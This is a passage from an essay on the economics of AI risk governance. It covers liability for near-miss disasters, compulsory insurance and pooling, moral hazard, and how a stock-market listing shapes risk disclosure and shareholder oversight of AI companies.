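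To get around this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for disasters that nearly happened. Suppose a careless release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster, an expected cost of $1 billion. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a small accident that does $10 million of damage and reveals the same carelessness. If a court added $100 billion to the bill for the small accident, the expected extra payment would also be $1 billion. The company would then have reason to take the larger danger into account, and the charge would come while it could still pay.

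Judges would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and the companies' lawyers would argue for much lower estimates. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. In this example they are 10,000 times as large, so the award probably wouldn't survive an appeal.

Compulsory insurance for AI disasters is hard to price, because insurers set prices from many similar past losses and no such record exists. A flaw in one popular model could also produce thousands of claims on the same day. In late 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. If private insurers won't sell enough cover, the government may have to provide it, as it did for nuclear power. In 1957 it promised up to $500 million on top of the $60 million insurers would offer.

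A pool also works only if the people who can cause accidents belong to it. Running a nuclear power station requires a licence, but anyone with a good enough computer can download an open model and remove its safeguards, and that person may have no assets or insurer.

Pooling could also make customers less careful. Anderson and colleagues argue that double liability had this effect on depositors. A hospital that expected the pool to cover any harm might check an AI system less thoroughly before using it on patients. Requiring the hospital to bear part of the loss would reduce this danger.

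These objections are strongest against using liability to compensate victims of the very worst disasters. A pool might still prevent some of those disasters, because better testing to prevent a $10 billion accident could also catch the flaw that would have caused a much larger one. It couldn't replace a regulator, though, because the companies would still take too little care to avoid losses larger than they could pay.

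### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 valued the company at more than $1 trillion and gave many more people money to lose if it has an accident. A listed company has to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. When an event is uncertain, courts judge its importance by its probability and size, much as a rich person might work out her stake in preventing a disaster.

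The calculation covers only the investor's losses. Suppose an AI model helps criminals steal $50 million from pensioners, and the company never has to repay them. The theft equals 0.005 per cent of a trillion-dollar company's value, so the company might reasonably decide that investors don't need to know. If the same flaw could lead a government to ban the model, the company would have to take disclosure much more seriously. Liability and regulation make disclosure more useful because they cause shareholders to lose money when the company's products harm other people.

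A stock market listing can bring some failures to light sooner. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that gave companies four business days to report a cyberattack after deciding that it mattered to investors. Short sellers, who make money when a share price falls, also have a reason to look for problems that a company denies. If a listed company's directors receive an alarming audit under the White House accord, they have to consider whether investors need to know.

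Just Security's article proposes going further by sending an independent oversight body's findings to shareholders. It cites a study of 52 listed American companies in which those with formal ways of handling risks to society had steadier share prices. That may be because oversight prevents nasty surprises, or because steadier companies are more likely to set it up.

Shareholders can also exit unusually easily. An investment fund that worries about Anthropic's safety tests can sell its shares within seconds, and Hirschman noted that unhappy shareholders tend to sell rather than complain. If enough of them sell, the price falls and executives who own shares lose money but may not learn which test worried the sellers.

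Giving the public a share of the profits wouldn't solve this. OpenAI's Sam Altman has floated giving the US government 5 per cent of the company through a national investment fund, according to VandeHei and Allen. The government would then gain whenever OpenAI's value rose, including when the cause was lighter regulation.

Shareholders who stay and complain may not have the votes to change anything. Meta had been publicly listed for 14 years when Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. He controls a majority of Meta's votes, so the other shareholders could not remove him even if they read every disclosure.
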